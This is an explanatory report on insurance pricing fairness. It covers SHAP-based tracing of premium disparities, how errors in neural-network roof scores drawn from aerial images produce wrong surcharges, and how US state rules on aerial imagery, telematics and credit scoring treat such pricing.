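An outcome test can show that group B pays more, but not which of 20 rating factors is the cause. Suppose the geometric mean of group B's premiums is 30% higher than the other group's. If the rating table has no interactions, the insurer can compare the two groups' geometric mean relativities for each factor. It might find ratios of 1.20 for postcode, 1.05 for mileage and 1.03 for type of car, which together account for the 30% difference (1.20 × 1.05 × 1.03 ≈ 1.30). Postcode contributes the most, so it is the factor to investigate first.

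Gaul and Potesky report that New York's letter suggests using regression coefficients and Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to find these "drivers of disparity". For a GBM, the insurer could average the log-scale SHAP values within each group. It should examine correlated factors, such as postcode and credit score, together.

After finding the factor, the insurer still has to check whether it is a proxy by fitting the claims model with and without the protected characteristic and seeing how much the factor's relativity changes. A plausible explanation isn't enough, because it may account for only part of the relativity. The junctions in Northside are real and would satisfy a reviewer who asked why the postcode should affect claims, but they explain a relativity of 1.10, not 1.65.

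Removing the factor may not solve the problem. If the insurer drops postcode and refits the model, credit score may capture part of the same pattern, and its relativity may rise, for example from 1.10 to 1.30. The insurer therefore has to repeat the test on the new model, and a readable table makes it easy to see which relativities have changed.

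## When a price depends on image recognition

A readable rating table explains less when one of its factors comes from a photograph. Home insurers use aerial images to assess a property without always sending an inspector, as Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026) explains. Some also turn the images into a roof score and use it to set premiums, according to the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's bulletin *Use of Aerial Imagery by Property & Casualty Insurers* (August 2026).

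### From the photograph to the premium

Suppose an aircraft photographs a house, and a neural network gives a probability of 0.83 that the roof is in poor condition. The insurer has chosen a threshold of 0.5, so it records the roof as "poor". A GLM then uses that record like any other rating factor, with a relativity of 1.3 for a poor roof.

Anyone can read the rating table in the second stage, but not the image-recognition network in the first. The relativity of 1.3 explains the price only if the roof is in poor condition, which the table cannot show. A saliency map might mark the corner of the roof that affected the network's output, but it would not show whether the network responded to missing shingles there or to a shadow.

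The insurer could instead train one large network on photographs, customer data and claims. This might predict better, because a photograph also shows trees, pools and outbuildings. But the network would produce no separate assessment of the roof for a homeowner to dispute. It might also learn to recognize poor neighbourhoods from the cars and gardens. If trees and pools matter, the insurer can use image models to record each one and give it its own line in the rating table.

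The score's meaning depends on how the vendor trained the network. If inspectors labelled the training photographs, "poor" is a prediction of what an inspector would say, and an inspection can prove it wrong. If the vendor trained the network on past claims, the score only means that similar-looking houses have cost insurers more, so a homeowner with a perfect roof could not show that it was false.

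### How many surcharges are wrong

Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 homes have poor roofs. The network catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they show what can happen with a fairly accurate model:

| | Flagged as poor | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor roof | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound roof | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

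The network classifies 945 of the 1,000 homes correctly, but a third of the homeowners who pay the surcharge (45 of 135) have sound roofs.

Claims data would not show this. Suppose a home with a sound roof costs the insurer $1,000 a year and one with a poor roof costs $1,460. The flagged homes then cost an average of $1,307 and the others $1,005, which gives a relativity of 1.3. A supervisor comparing the two groups' claims would find that the surcharge matched the difference in cost. But each of the 45 flagged homeowners with sound roofs pays about $300 too much, while the 90 with poor roofs each pay about $150 less than their homes cost the insurer.

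If all 45 got their records corrected, only the poor roofs would remain in the flagged group, and the relativity would have to rise to about 1.45. An insurer that corrected the records without refitting the GLM would lose about $13,500 a year. It therefore has some reason not to invite disputes unless it also plans to update its prices.

The insurer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. If the network then caught only 75 of the poor roofs but wrongly flagged just nine sound ones, 11% of the surcharges would be wrong instead of 33%. The choice of threshold affects many customers' prices, but it does not appear in the rating table.

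The share of wrong surcharges also depends on where the insurer uses the network. In a newer suburb, perhaps only 20 of 1,000 roofs are poor. With the original threshold, the network would flag 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 sound roofs, so 73% of the surcharges would be wrong.

### What supervisors and homeowners can ask for

A supervisor should ask for the definition of a poor roof, the threshold for flagging one, and error rates measured against inspections. Error rates should be broken down by roof type, because an overall rate can hide large differences. For example, if 800 of 900 sound roofs are asphalt and 100 are tile, a network that wrongly flags 20 asphalt roofs (2.5%) and 25 tile roofs (25%) has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Results by area matter for the same reason, and because false alarms concentrated in certain neighbourhoods could fall mainly on one ethnic group.

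The definition should distinguish damage from appearance. In 2024, Pennsylvania's regulator reviewed images that insurers had relied on to drop customers and found that many showed only discoloration, streaking or other cosmetic problems, according to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*. If labelers mark streaked roofs as poor in the training photographs, the network will learn to do the same, and testing it against their labels will not reveal the mistake.

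Homeowners need the image, its date and a way to correct the record. The date matters because a network can describe a photograph correctly and still be wrong about the house. Suppose every photograph is a year old, and owners have since replaced 18 of the 90 poor roofs that the network caught. Then 63 of the 135 surcharges are wrong, nearly half. Limiting the age of images does not fully solve this problem. *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1 With Changes on Images* (Rabb, 2026) quotes David Tobias of the imagery company Nearmap, who warns that an image within the limit may still predate a repair.

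Human review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a reviewer checks the 135 flagged photographs and clears 36 of the 45 sound roofs, but also nine of the 90 poor ones. Of the 90 surcharges that remain, nine are wrong, or 10%. But a reviewer who sees only the old photographs will miss every roof the owner has replaced since, which an inspection would catch. At $150 each, inspecting all 135 homes would cost $20,250, about as much as the 45 homeowners with sound roofs would together overpay in a year and a half.

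### Rules on losing cover and rules on paying more

State rules on aerial images mostly protect homeowners from losing their insurance, and only a few deal with price. One example is the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1344* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. If an insurer cancels or refuses to renew a policy because of aerial images, it must provide date-stamped copies or explain how to get them. It must also tell the owner what repairs would reverse the decision, offer an appeal and allow at least 60 days to fix the problem. These requirements don't apply if the insurer renews the policy but charges 30% more.

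The Indiana Code (2026) is even narrower because its requirements apply when aerial images are the sole reason for a nonrenewal. An insurer that also cites the roof's age may be able to avoid those requirements.

Colorado went furthest on prices in March 2026, when its Division of Insurance issued *Division Position Concerning Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers in Decision Making* (2026). This non-binding bulletin counts "rating impacts" as adverse actions, alongside nonrenewals and denied claims. Under the bulletin, insurers should not base such an action solely on what an image shows, and they should give the customer a real chance to dispute the image or prove they have made repairs. The action should also be consistent with the insurer's rate filings. In the roof example, an insurer following the bulletin would need further evidence before it applied the 1.3.

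Colorado may also retreat from this position. A proposed revision would remove pricing and rating from the bulletin, allow images up to 18 months old, and let insurers act on "signs" of degradation instead of evidence. The Consumer Federation of America objected to the revision in its *Comments on Draft of Revised Bulletin No. B-5.57* (September 1, 2026) and complained that the state had given no reason for the changes.

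| State | Status | Oldest image normally allowed | Does it cover prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Guidance, March 2026; revision proposed | 12 months | Yes, but not under the proposed revision |
| Vermont | Guidance, August 2026 | 24 months | Partly |
| Georgia | Law, from January 2027 | 12 months | No |
| Indiana | Law, from July 2026 | 24 months | No |
| California | Bill, passed by the Assembly in May 2026 | 180 days | No |

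Vermont's bulletin covers only some aspects of pricing. Its guideline on the age of images applies to any decision that affects the consumer, while its steps for notice and disputes concern nonrenewals, cancellations and claims. In Michigan, insurers must file rates that involve aerial imagery and let policyholders dispute the findings, according to ResourcePro's *Michigan Issues New Guidelines for Insurers' Use of Aerial Imagery*. A New York bill would go further and regulate the use of images for premium increases above a certain size, but BillTrack50's *NY S09156* (2026) shows it in committee since February.

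The California bill's 180-day limit would not apply to an image that contributed to a decision only through a catastrophe or wildfire model that the state had reviewed (CalMatters, *AB 1559*, 2026). This exception makes some sense for a model of how fire spreads through a district, where one outdated photograph may matter little, but it would make much less sense for a roof score, where each photograph determines one family's surcharge.

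There is a case for stricter rules for nonrenewals than for surcharges, because losing cover can put a mortgage at risk, whereas a $300 surcharge usually does not, and because state regulators already review rates. But they check the relativity for poor roofs, not whether a particular roof is poor. If only nonrenewals trigger a right to see the image, an insurer can avoid a dispute by keeping the customer and raising the price. The increases can also be larger than in the example. United Policyholders' *No protection this Florida homeowner was dropped by his insurer* (2026) describes a man who found new cover and then faced a 25% increase that the insurer justified with drone footage.

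National rules might eventually reduce these differences. State legislators discussed a draft model law in June 2026. In *Comments on the NCOIL Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026), Nearmap broadly supported the draft but asked for a tighter limit on the age of images. More recent images would help homeowners, but Nearmap also has a commercial interest in such a limit because it sells them.

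### When the network belongs to a vendor

Many insurers would buy the roof score instead of building the network. Examiners could at least learn this from the answers to the NAIC's draft questions. Version 5.0 lists 25 types of data, with separate lines for aerial imagery, image or video analysis, and telematics. For each type, the insurer explains how its models use the data and names any outside vendor. For a high-risk model, the insurer also states who developed it and whether the insurer can modify it.

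An examiner should ask what happens when the vendor updates the network. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC's working group that a vendor's change can alter how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. If an update raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, another 27 homeowners with sound roofs would pay the surcharge, even though the rating table would be the same. The insurer's contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of updates, and the insurer should test each new version before using it to set prices.

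A vendor can have good reasons to keep its network's weights and training photographs secret, and a homeowner has little use for them. The photograph of the homeowner's roof, its date and the definition of "poor" reveal almost nothing about how the network works. Error rates don't reveal much either, and an insurer can measure them without the weights by submitting photographs of 1,000 recently inspected roofs. With 100 sound tile roofs in the sample, a false-alarm rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to show a problem.

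An insurer that can't get or measure these figures can't properly answer a homeowner who disputes a score. Colorado's bulletin applies equally to vendors' tools and insurers' own. In Kentucky, an insurer facing a complaint may have to show independent confirmation of a problem it found in an image, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Kentucky bulletin regarding satellite and aerial imagery for nonrenewal cancellation and denials* (2026). The Kentucky bulletin concerns denials, cancellations and nonrenewals, but the same evidence would be just as useful in a dispute about price.

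### Telematics and dashcams

Motor insurers face a similar problem when they price from driving data, such as mileage, speed and braking, recorded by telematics devices. A surcharge for "12 hard stops in 1,000 miles" is fairly easy to understand if the insurer defines a hard stop, although the data don't show whether the driver was careless or braked to avoid a child. If the insurer combines dozens of measurements into one score, the driver again has little specific to dispute.

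A dashcam score is closer to the roof score, because a network has to classify what the video shows. Suppose a driver-facing camera wrongly detects phone use once every 50 hours. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would get six false reports in that time. The driver could dispute them only by watching the clips, so the insurer would have to keep the clips for at least as long as the reports affect the price. A roof is easier to check, because the homeowner can usually still inspect it when the bill arrives.

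### Is a roof score fairer than a credit score?

Insurers could argue that a roof score is fairer than the credit-based scores many of them use. A bad roof lets in water, so its connection with claims is obvious, but it is harder to explain why credit history predicts them. The homeowner can look at the roof, dispute the score and make repairs. Legislators have also tried to stop insurers from using credit data. For example, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 507* (2026) proposed to prohibit this in both underwriting and rating.

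This argument is convincing for the roof's condition, but less so for a score the homeowner cannot check. Federal law lets customers check and dispute a credit report that raised their premium. A homeowner in Georgia whose premium rises because of a roof score gets none of the rights in the state's new image law. In practice, the credit report may be easier to correct than the roof score, even though the homeowner can see the roof.

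A homeowner who could in principle replace a poor roof may also be unable to afford it. If a new roof costs $15,000 and lowers the premium by $300 a year, the premium savings alone would take 50 years to cover the cost. Poor roofs are probably more common among people with little money, so the surcharge may fall on many of the same households as a surcharge for bad credit. The insurer can point to higher claim costs to justify the surcharge when the roof really is poor, but not when the roof is sound.
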